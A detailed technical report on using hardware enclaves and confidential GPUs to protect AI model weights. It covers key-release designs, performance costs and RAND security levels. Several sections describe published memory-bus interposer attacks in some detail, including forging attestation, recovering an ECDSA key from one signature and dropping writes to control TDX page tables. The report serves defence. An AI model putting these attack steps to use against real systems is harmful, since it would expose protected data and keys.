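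AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also lists ways to carry out the attack that may not require opening the server, such as using full operating-system privileges on a machine with a non-compliant memory module. Unlike the later attacks, this one has a simple remedy. As *Rogue Memory* explains, the computer can test at start-up whether two addresses share the same cells, and Intel already did this for TDX and its newer version of SGX.

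WireTap only records traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the attack builds a dictionary of ciphertexts for data with few possible values. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers used it to extract an SGX server's attestation key.

Battering RAM alters memory traffic using an interposer that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that built it with the University of Birmingham. The interposer gets past a start-up check because it begins redirecting addresses only later, "with just a flip of a switch", according to its developers' website, which The Hacker News (2025) quotes. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes the results on Intel and AMD processors. On Intel's, the researchers copied ciphertext from a victim's enclave into one of their own and read the plaintext there. On AMD's, they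 recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting, so the secure processor attested that the malicious machine was legitimate.

The TEE.fail attack, which became public on 28 October 2025, worked on both DDR5 and TDX. Six days earlier, Keysight had written that two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, did not directly apply to either.

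### How one signature gave away a key

Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. It could observe only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least 16 channels on a DDR5 server to enable SGX or TDX. They therefore modified the host's kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also flushed the caches to make the processor read from memory, and controlled the enclave's execution to synchronize it with their recording equipment.

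Their target was a signature made with ECDSA, a common signing method. To sign a digest h, the program picks a new secret number k, derives a number r from it, and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where d is the private key and n is a public constant. The signature consists of r and s, so anyone who learns k can work out the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

To derive r, the program processes k a few bits at a time and uses each group to choose a table entry. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and matched each choice against it. This gave them k, and therefore an Intel attestation key, from a single signing operation.

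They also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5. OpenSSL's code was written to run in the same time whatever the key, and AMD's ciphertext hiding was available on the chip, but neither protected the keys. Ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop a board attached to the memory bus from doing so.

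### DDRop and the missing writes

The TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down, which an operator or a program might notice. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, describe an attack that runs at full DDR5 speed. They explain that DDR5's command format makes the address redirection used in earlier attacks impractical, so their interposer discards writes instead. It corrupts a write command and blocks the signal that would report the error. The memory module then ignores the command and keeps the old data.

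On Intel TDX, this gave them control over page tables:

1. The attacker starts a virtual machine and prepares old ciphertext in a page of memory.
2. The TDX module turns that page into a page table and writes empty entries to it.
3. The interposer drops these writes, so the old ciphertext remains and decrypts to entries of the attacker's choice.
4. The attacker's virtual machine can now reach any physical address in the server.

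The attacker's next options depend on the TDX integrity mode. In the default mode, called logical integrity, the attacker can corrupt another virtual machine's control data. These data are encrypted with a different key, so the change decrypts to noise, but each attempt has a 50 percent chance of turning on the debug setting. Once that setting is on, the hypervisor can copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original control data, so the victim's attestation status does not change.

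The optional cryptographic mode stops attackers from tampering with data protected by someone else's key, but they can still change their own virtual machine's control data, including its launch measurement. A machine running malicious code can therefore obtain an attestation report that describes an approved program. This is probably enough to steal model weights, because a key management service that accepts the report would send the decryption key to the attacker.

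SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system and that earlier attacks could only read data. The team has published the board designs and firmware.

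### Why one stolen attestation key matters everywhere

A debug attack exposes the virtual machines on one server. A stolen attestation key can deceive clients who have never used that server.

On Intel's platforms, the Provisioning Certification Enclave certifies the keys that sign attestation reports for both SGX and TDX. Chuang and colleagues extracted this enclave's key from a machine that had the latest firmware and Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status, so requiring current firmware would not have stopped them. With the key, they could certify attestation keys they had made themselves and sign reports with any contents, on any computer.

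They also defeated Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends enclaves to GPUs. They presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, alongside a forged TDX report. They ran a language-model front end and a notebook program without enclave protection, and both passed attestation.

If the key service accepts attestation reports from any genuine Intel processor, the physical security of the data centre that normally runs the model offers little protection. A thief can buy a server with the same type of processor, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to forge a report and request the weights' decryption key. The attestation check won't stop the request, though the thief still has to reach the key service and get past any other access controls.

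Revocation can limit the damage if somebody knows which key leaked. The manufacturer can add the key's certificate to a revocation list, and every client that checks the list will reject reports that rely on it. But a careful thief gives the manufacturer no reason to revoke the key, because a forged signature looks the same as a real one. The same processor's identity appearing in several places at once might be a clue that its key was stolen.

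Replacing keys across all servers is a good response to a flaw that a patch has closed, but an attacker with an interposer can extract the new keys the same way as the old ones. The manufacturer could instead revoke every affected processor model, but customers would then also lose the use of uncompromised servers.

### Outside the threat model

AMD and Intel do not dispute that the attacks work. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD responded the same way in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a report from researchers at KU Leuven and other universities. Intel also said that TEE.fail did not change its position. According to SC Media, both companies also place DDRop outside their threat models.

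The exclusion predates the attacks. AMD refers to its published technical paper on SEV-SNP, and Chuang and colleagues cite documents in which neither company promises complete protection against physical access. The manufacturers assume that the server is in a data centre whose operator keeps intruders out. They sometimes go further than their threat model requires. In December 2025, for example, AMD released firmware to counter a different physical attack.

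But customers buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator. Wilke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, describes enclaves as designed to keep out even the infrastructure operator, with memory encryption to prevent physical attacks. With physical attacks out of scope, enclaves can protect a customer from the cloud company's software and its remote administrators, but not from the company itself if it is willing to open its own servers.

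The gap is widest in blockchain projects, where strangers often run the servers at home or anywhere else they choose. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system that uses TDX, and showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions early. In another project, Secret, they took a private key directly from one server's enclave and used it to obtain the master key shared by the whole network. That attack did not involve the attestation key, so protecting attestation alone would not have prevented it.

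Some of these attacks also require control of the host's software. TEE.fail requires a compromised operating-system kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), and DDRop assumes the attacker already controls the hypervisor and BIOS. A technician who can open the server but has no administrator access would need an accomplice or another exploit. This is a real obstacle in a large cloud company that assigns hardware maintenance and system administration to different people.

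The need to control the host software is no obstacle for the operator as a whole, or for someone who bought the server. Manufacturers can't count it as an additional defence either, because enclaves are supposed to withstand hostile host software. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop needs one brief visit to install a board, after which the attack runs entirely in software. Someone could also install the board while the server was on its way to the data centre.

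### What better protection would cost

Restoring early SGX's counters and integrity tree would address the underlying weakness. The tree is needed because an attacker could otherwise replay an old counter along with the old data.

Suppose each 64-byte line of memory needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte value for detecting changes. This adds 25 percent, or 250 gigabytes for a terabyte of weights, before counting the rest of the tree. If each node covers eight counters, the number of levels for a memory of M bytes is

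⌈log₈(M / 64)⌉

which gives 7 levels for 128 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. The depth grows slowly, but the lowest level of counters grows from 16 megabytes to 125 gigabytes. A processor can keep a good part of the smaller set in its caches, whereas with the larger set it would often have to fetch counters from memory before it could use the data. This is why the scheme suited early SGX, with its small protected area.

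A compromise might be to build the tree only for keys, page tables and control data, which are small and were the targets of DDRop's attacks on TDX. Weights don't change after loading, so they need freshness less. But the rest of the virtual machine's memory would still be open to replay, including the variables of the program that handles the weights. Intel doesn't appear to be moving towards a full tree. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists planned additions to TDX, such as better attestation and protected connections to devices, but not memory freshness.

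Randomised encryption without an integrity tree would add less overhead but give only partial protection. It would defeat the dictionaries in WireTap and TEE.fail, because equal values would no longer produce equal ciphertexts. It would still need space for the random numbers, and it wouldn't stop replay, since the attacker can restore an old ciphertext together with its random number. An update can't add randomised encryption to current processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine.

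Another approach is to put the memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no socket for an interposer. This limits memory capacity, because the package has limited room and the owner can't add or replace modules later. A skilled attacker may also be able to open the package. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that a researcher recovered encrypted configuration data from older AMD programmable chips by shining light through the back of the silicon.

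AMD's planned Versal TR chips are meant to counter that kind of attack. They have a second, sensor-filled layer of silicon bonded to the back of the main one, and they will not start if someone removes that layer. They are programmable chips for uses such as defence and networking, not server processors. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. The sensors protect the chip but not the wires to external memory, so a server would need something like a tamper-detecting case around the whole motherboard. TechRadar notes that customers who build such protection themselves today face higher costs, need specialist engineering and risk having to redesign the board.

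The current remedy is to control where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions that blockchain projects are introducing. One verifies that a server is in a secure cloud facility, and the other accepts only individual processors on an approved list. The list makes a key stolen from a second-hand server useless, because that server's processor isn't on it. Somebody has to update the list whenever a server is replaced and, before adding a processor, make sure that nobody has tampered with it.

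Such a list works best for a developer that runs its model in its own guarded building, where a thief would have to bring an interposer past the guards. It is less useful to a customer who wants protection from the cloud company, because that company controls the building and vouches for the processors in it. It also does not help if a government orders the operator to open the server, which De Meulemeester and colleagues name as one route to physical access.

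## Encrypting weights and releasing them to attested processors and GPUs

A model owner who wants to use someone else's servers has to get the weights into an enclave without exposing them on the way. In a reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner encrypts the finished weights, and a key management service (KMS) releases the key only to an approved enclave program.

That program is a general-purpose loader that decrypts and runs whatever model it receives. It can't contain secrets, because the server's operator normally has an unencrypted copy and could reverse-engineer it. The same loader can serve many models and may rarely need to change, which makes it easier to check.

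### One model, from training to an answer

The design uses envelope encryption, which means encrypting the data with one key and then encrypting that key with another. Here the data key encrypts the weights, and the wrapping key encrypts the data key and never leaves the KMS. A one-terabyte model goes through these steps:

1. Training ends, and the weights are in plaintext on the owner's servers.
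2. The owner encrypts the weights with a new data key, and the KMS encrypts, or wraps, the data key.
3. The owner puts the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key into ordinary cloud storage.
4. The host starts the enclave. The loader copies in the encrypted weights and generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private.
5. The enclave sends the KMS the wrapped data key and an attestation report that contains the public key.
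6. The KMS checks the report. If the report is acceptable, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU.
8. A user's prompt arrives, the GPU computes the answer, and the enclave sends the answer out.

Write W for the weights, D for the data key, K for the wrapping key and P for the enclave's public key. Until the weights leave for the GPU, the storage service, the host and the network handle only these ciphertexts:

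E(D, W), E(K, D) and E(P, D)

The new public key in step 5 helps against relay attacks. An attacker who forwards the enclave's genuine report to the KMS gets back E(P, D), which they can't decrypt without the private key inside the enclave. The data key stays secret even if the attacker can read the TLS connection, unless they have extracted that private key.

Using two keys also makes the wrapping key easy to replace, because the KMS re-encrypts only 32 bytes instead of a terabyte. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data under one key, which makes large weights harder to encrypt. AES-GCM, a common choice, also limits a single message to about 69 gigabytes, so the owner would have to encrypt a terabyte in at least 15 pieces.

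The table shows where plaintext exists at each stage.

| Stage | Weights in plaintext | Data key in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Training servers and any backups | Does not exist yet |
| Encryption | The machine that encrypts them | The same machine, and the KMS while it wraps the key |
| Storage and delivery | Nowhere, if the owner has destroyed the original copies | Nowhere |
| Key release | Nowhere | The KMS, then the processor's enclave |
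| Decryption | The processor's enclave | The processor's enclave |
| Transfer to the GPU | The two ends, but not the connection between them | The processor's enclave, until the loader erases it |
| Answering prompts | GPU memory and arithmetic units | Nowhere, if the loader has erased it |

In the table, data in the processor's enclave count as plaintext even though the memory chips hold them in encrypted form.

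The service provider can decrypt the user's prompt and forward it to the enclave, but then the provider can read it. Alternatively, the user can check the enclave's attestation report and encrypt the prompt with a public key from that report, so that only the enclave can read it. The weights are equally protected either way.

Companies have started to package this procedure for ordinary data centres. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a version for containers, the bundles in which companies usually deliver server software. Each group of containers runs in a small confidential virtual machine, and a "key broker service" releases the keys. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a similar project that ships the encrypted weights inside a container image. Red Hat presented this as work in development, not a supported product.

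### Where to keep the wrapping key

The owner can use the cloud company's KMS, run a KMS on a separate machine, or put one inside the enclave.

The cloud company's KMS is the most convenient, because it may already support attestation checks, but administrators can edit its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who has taken over the model owner's administrator account at AWS:

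1. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in the owner's cloud storage, and the KMS key that protects them.
2. The attacker edits the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt.
3. The KMS unwraps the data key for them, and they decrypt the weights on any computer they like.

The enclave's memory protection and attestation still work, but the attacker doesn't need to defeat either. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, since it runs the key management service (KMS). An owner who bought enclaves to avoid trusting that company would then be trusting it with the key.

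If the owner runs the KMS on its own machine, a stolen cloud account is no longer enough to get the data key. But the owner's engineers have to build a service that protects its keys, is reachable over an outside network and checks attestation reports correctly, and a mistake in any of these could expose the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong, because whoever administers the machine can presumably still change it.

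With a KMS inside the enclave, the encryption key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this design. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key disappears when they shut down. Engineers can keep one enclave running continuously to hold the key in memory, but they then need a plan for crashes. An updated version of the program also has a different measurement, so the old version needs a rule for deciding whether to hand over the key, and whoever controls that rule can misuse it.

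Wherever the KMS runs, the owner has to withdraw approval from old enclave programs. Otherwise an attacker can start an outdated version with a known flaw, obtain the data key legitimately, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

One proposal for especially dangerous models is to keep the KMS offline and connect it only when an enclave has to decrypt the weights. This is feasible because a server needs the data key only when it loads the model, after which the weights stay in GPU memory. A KMS that is online for ten minutes a day is reachable less than 1 percent of the time. An attacker can still wait for those ten minutes, but the owner can monitor such a short period much more easily, and each key release in the log should match a server that the owner meant to start. However, a server that crashes at night can't reload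 its model until a person or an automatic procedure reconnects the KMS.

### Extending the enclave to the GPU

An owner could avoid the GPU altogether, but the model would run very slowly. In *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, Dong and Wang (2025) ran a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on processor cores inside a TDX virtual machine. It generated 3.4 tokens per second, compared with 69 on an unprotected GPU.

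Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to include the GPU:

- The processor and the GPU can each have an enclave, with an encrypted connection between them. The processor's enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU.
- The KMS can release the data key directly to the GPU's enclave. The rest of the server then only passes on ciphertext and needs no enclave of its own.
- The server can attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's enclave and block all other software from using it. The weights then cross the connection unencrypted, so someone with instruments could read them there.

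Nvidia's GPUs use two enclaves. The company introduced this with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and continued it in Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. They explain that the GPU's protection works only together with a confidential virtual machine on the processor, which rules out releasing the key to the GPU alone. The procedure is roughly this:

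1. The GPU checks Nvidia's signatures on its firmware before running it.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 session keys from it.
3. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from most control registers and from the "compute protected region", which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
4. The virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation report and checks it. The user can then mark the GPU as ready for work.
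5. The virtual machine encrypts the weights with a session key and puts them in a staging buffer, a piece of memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them into the protected region.

The staging buffer is necessary because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory.

Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU for attestation. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation report. The virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked. It then compares the report's 64 measurement records with Nvidia's reference values. A genuine report may still come from a GPU in another computer, as TEE.fail showed.

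Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space from the host. With protection on, 1,042 still returned nonzero values, and Nvidia has not documented what they all do. They also found some information about queued commands in plaintext. A hostile host could track the commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The researchers reported no theft of weights, but they could not inspect the closed-source CUDA software that moves the weights to the GPU, and they rated the security of that path as unknown.

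### Plaintext in GPU memory

According to Jain and colleagues, the weights are in plaintext in the GPU's memory because encrypting the memory would slow down every forward pass too much. The firewall restricts who can read the memory but does not encrypt its contents. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but the studies that examined the design contradict this.

Plaintext in GPU memory is less dangerous than plaintext in ordinary server memory, because the GPU's memory chips are inside its package, where an interposer can't reach them. Gu and colleagues point out that opening the package to probe the connections would be difficult and could easily destroy the GPU. Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks, but an attacker who succeeded would not have to break any encryption.

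### Links between GPUs

A model with a terabyte of weights needs at least six B200 GPUs, because each has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over fast connections called NVLink.

Jain and colleagues describe the connections between GPUs as encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. Gu and colleagues, citing an Nvidia presentation, report that Hopper leaves them unencrypted for speed. Hopper's multi-GPU mode instead assigns all the connected GPUs to one customer, so that no other customer shares the links. Someone who tapped the links could still read the traffic.

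Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and lets several customers share one server. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) of Phala, another confidential-computing company, tested this on a server with eight B300s. The server can be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. When two customers had two GPUs each, each could see only its own GPUs, and data moved between a customer's GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. Software problems kept Yin and Wang from running computations on groups of four or eight.

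They also found that attestation doesn't cover Fabric Manager, the host program that sets up the groups and routes NVLink traffic, so customers can't check the program or its settings. Encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, but customers have to trust the host to keep the groups separate.

Connections between servers are a bigger problem. Network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead go through the processors at both ends, with extra encryption on the way.

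The planned remedy, trusted I/O, would let a virtual machine check a device and then give it direct access to private memory over a connection with built-in encryption. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but Nvidia's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

### Why small transfers cost most

Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 percent of its normal rate. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands into and out of the GPU, and depends heavily on how many separate transfers the software makes.

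The time to move n bytes is approximately

t(n) = t₀ + n / B

where t₀ is a fixed cost per transfer and B is the speed for large transfers. Asad and Grunseid's measurements on a B200 fit this formula with t₀ at about 30 microseconds and B at about 10 gigabytes per second. Moving 64 kilobytes in one piece takes about 35 microseconds. Moving the same data in sixteen pieces takes about 500, because each piece incurs the fixed cost.

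Unprotected transfers also have a fixed delay, but it is shorter, and the transfers can overlap. Yin and Wang timed copies of just 32 bytes from the GPU. Without protection, each copy took 17 microseconds, or 13 when sixteen streams ran at once. With protection, the times were 40 and 39, so running copies in parallel saved almost no time.

Commands to the GPU also have to cross the encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, in the popular serving program vLLM. It sent about 185 commands for each step of writing an answer, which adds

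185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

With eight requests in a batch, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it. The added time stays the same for larger batches, whose steps take longer, so the percentage slowdown falls. CUDA graphs, which record GPU commands once and replay them as a group, remove most of the added time.

Yin and Wang attribute nearly all of the slowdown in their vLLM tests to small copies that required newly allocated memory, not to sending commands. The two teams used different GPUs and software versions, so both may be right about their own systems.

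### Measured slowdowns

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) report tests on single H100s. The table compares their results with those for Blackwell. Every figure is the share of normal throughput lost, recalculated where a study used a different base.

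| Study | Model | GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests per second | 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Several, swapped in and out | 1 H100 | Batches of requests | 31–41% |
| Yin and Wang | GPT-OSS-120B | B300 | 1.19 requests per second | 1% |
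| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6-27B | 1 B300 | 128 requests at once, default settings | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6-27B | 1 B300 | The same, with one setting changed | 9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | 64 requests at once, unmodified software | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 requests at once, modified software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s | 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
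| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 B200s | The same | 1.5% |

The software affects the performance loss more than the size of the model does. vLLM normally prepares the next step while results from the last one are still leaving the GPU. These transfers can't overlap when protection is on, so trying to overlap them only wasted time on the B300. Yin and Wang turned the feature off with one setting and recovered 57 percent of the loss. The low figure for GPT-OSS-120B is weak evidence about capacity, because requests arrived so slowly that the connection was idle most of the time.

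Swapping models is slow because all the weights have to cross the encrypted connection again. Loading GPT-OSS-120B onto a B300 took 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several secure channels in advance and using them in parallel. They don't report a loading time without protection, so it is unclear how much of the 287 seconds was due to encryption.

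NVLink encryption is the main remaining cause of slowdown when a model runs on several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 18 percent less bandwidth between B200s and about four times the delay for small writes. The effect on the model's speed depends on how engineers divide it. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, which must then combine their results at every layer. For MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown while keeping 94 percent of the speed.

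The loss is larger for short answers. With eight GPUs and prompts of 1,024 tokens, it was 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens and about 3 percent for answers of 2,048. Processing the prompt requires the GPUs to exchange a lot of data, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

Longer prompts can increase or reduce the performance loss. MiniMax-M2.7, running on four GPUs with part of each layer split between them, lost 9 percent at 4,000 tokens and 14.5 percent at 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B, running on eight GPUs without that split, the loss fell from 11 percent to 2 percent. The models also differ, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

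These results suggest a performance loss of a few percent for carefully tuned software and 15 to 40 percent for unadapted software. The lowest figures come from companies that have an interest in reporting small losses, and many of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. None of the studies tested a model with a trillion weights.

### Checking the enclave program

Attestation doesn't show whether an approved program would leak the weights, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to read its source code. The model owner and the service provider can own the code jointly, or they can publish it so users can inspect it too.

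Harmless source code can still produce a malicious program if somebody has tampered with the computer that builds it. A reproducible build guards against this by producing exactly the same file every time, so each party can build the program independently and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the code, assembling the container and packaging the enclave image. Without a reproducible build, specialists can use binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, but this is slower and less certain. The parties can also use a program that an outside group has built and checked, if they have good reason to trust that group.

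A reproducible build doesn't help if all the parties start from the same compromised component. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty container and adding only the libraries that the program needs. The build tools need the same care. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk on Intel's SGX, which showed that developers' tools were being downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them.

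This advice is hard to follow for a large model. The enclave needs a kernel, GPU drivers, numerical libraries and a serving program such as vLLM, and the other parties can't audit all of it because some of Nvidia's software is closed-source. Performance fixes add to the work. One of Yin and Wang's improvements was a patch of about 30 lines to vLLM, and even a change that small gives the enclave a new measurement, so the parties have to review the patch, rebuild the program and approve the result before the KMS will release a key.

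### Why training is harder to protect

The reference design covers only inference, and it begins with plaintext weights on the training servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner either harden those servers and destroy the plaintext after encryption, or train the model inside enclaves from the start. The first option still leaves the weights exposed during training, which can last months.

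Training inside enclaves works on a small scale. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of about 40 billion weights on eight B200s in one server, and protection made each step take 11 to 13 percent longer. The slowdown rose to 24 percent for one of the models when it used FP8, a compact number format that normally speeds up training. FP8 made the arithmetic faster, but the GPUs still had to exchange encrypted results, so the exchange took up a larger share of each step.

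Large developers train on thousands of GPUs across many servers, and the GPUs must constantly exchange results. In confidential mode, all this traffic would have to take the slow route through the processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect, but it could be far larger than the 11 to 13 percent they found within one server.

Training also involves more people and more changes than inference. An inference enclave can run the same loader for months, but researchers often revise training code, examine intermediate results and restart from saved copies of the weights. Each revision would need a new approval, and each saved copy would need encryption. Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's detailed timing and profiling tools because they could leak protected data, but engineers rely on those tools to diagnose slow training runs.

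## How far enclaves reduce the risk of weight theft

How much an enclave helps depends on who is trying to steal the weights and how. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and describes the security that would stop each. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials.

| Level | Attackers that the system should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
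|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights and a log of who accesses them |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, approval by more than one person |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Enclaves, hardware limits on outgoing data |
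| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware |

Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. In 2024, RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve level 5. Its experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed on basic points about the highest levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

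### What level 4 requires of an enclave

RAND first calls for enclaves at level 4. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise its conditions, which also apply at level 5:

- The enclave must include protection against physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must come from inside the enclave and stay there.
- The enclave may run only code that somebody has specified in advance, audited and signed. The audit must confirm that the code doesn't leak the weights.

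Commercial products fail the first condition. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU enclaves had no protection against physical attack, and attacks using interposers have since broken the enclaves on AMD's and Intel's processors too. These published attacks contradict RAND's later guide to enclaves, which repeats a digital-asset company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

An owner could meet the second condition with some current products, but not with the usual arrangement, in which the owner creates the data key on its own servers, outside any enclave.

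Attestation can enforce the third condition once somebody has done the audit, which Nvidia's closed-source software makes difficult.

### A draft standard for level 5

In March 2026, a non-profit called the SL5 Task Force published the first draft of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force plans for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. It wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

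In the draft, a "Weight Enclave" is much larger than a processor enclave. It is a separate network, in a single building, that contains every machine with direct access to the weights. It connects only to the company's wider secure network, which has no outside connections, and the rate at which data can leave is physically limited. The machines run only tested and signed code, so researchers can't experiment on them interactively.

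Hardware protection in the GPU is one layer inside this network. The GPU has to control which parts of its memory the host can read, encrypt its links to other GPUs, and resist tampering wherever it holds plaintext. Nvidia's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on an enclave in the main processor. An attacker who breaks the processor's enclave, as several research teams have done, may get past the GPU's defences too.

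Thiergart and colleagues also want a defence against composition attacks. Suppose a GPU accepts only signed operations, such as copying a block of data or adding two arrays. Each operation may be harmless on its own, but a hostile host could arrange them in an order that moves weights into memory it can read. Current products have no defence against this, but the GPU's firmware could enforce an approved order, or engineers could merge the operations into larger programs and verify that no combination of these leaks anything.

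It is unclear whether suitable chips will be available in time. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. RAND also expected companies to need help from the national security community.

### Seven routes to the weights

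| Route | Effect of an enclave | Most useful additional control |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen storage | Closes it, as long as the key is safe | A key service outside the same cloud account |
| Compromised host | Narrows it | Strict checks of firmware versions and settings |
| Dishonest cloud operator | Narrows it | Control of the building and the key service |
| Insider who approves malicious code | Leaves it open | Two-person approval |
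| Fault in the serving program | Leaves it open | A smaller program, limits on outgoing data |
| Copies in training systems and backups | Leaves it open | Fewer copies |
| Reconstruction from the model's answers | Leaves it open | Limits on queries, monitoring across accounts |

Encryption by itself makes stolen storage useless without the key. The enclave lets the owner use the weights without giving that key to an ordinary server.

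An attacker with a **compromised host** still needs a flaw in the enclave that the owner's version checks don't cover. A **dishonest cloud operator** also has physical access and may run the key service. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically.

An **insider who gets malicious code approved** doesn't have to defeat the enclave. The enclave may even help the insider, because monitoring tools on the host can't observe what the code is doing.

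A **fault in the serving program** can let outsiders into the enclave, and the host is well placed to exploit one because it carries all the enclave's traffic. The host can pose as a server that the enclave contacts, such as one that looks up network addresses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the enclave reads the reply could give an attacker control of the program.

An enclave may not prevent theft if the weights are also stored somewhere less secure, because a thief would take that copy instead. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI on protecting data centres and weights, mentions that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops.

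In **reconstruction**, a customer sends many prompts and trains another model on the answers. The new model imitates the original without containing its weights. An enclave can't prevent this, because it is supposed to send out answers. RAND recommends limiting how fast each customer can query the model. Because an attacker can spread the queries over many false identities, it also recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all accounts. RAND considers these defences less reliable than most of its other measures.

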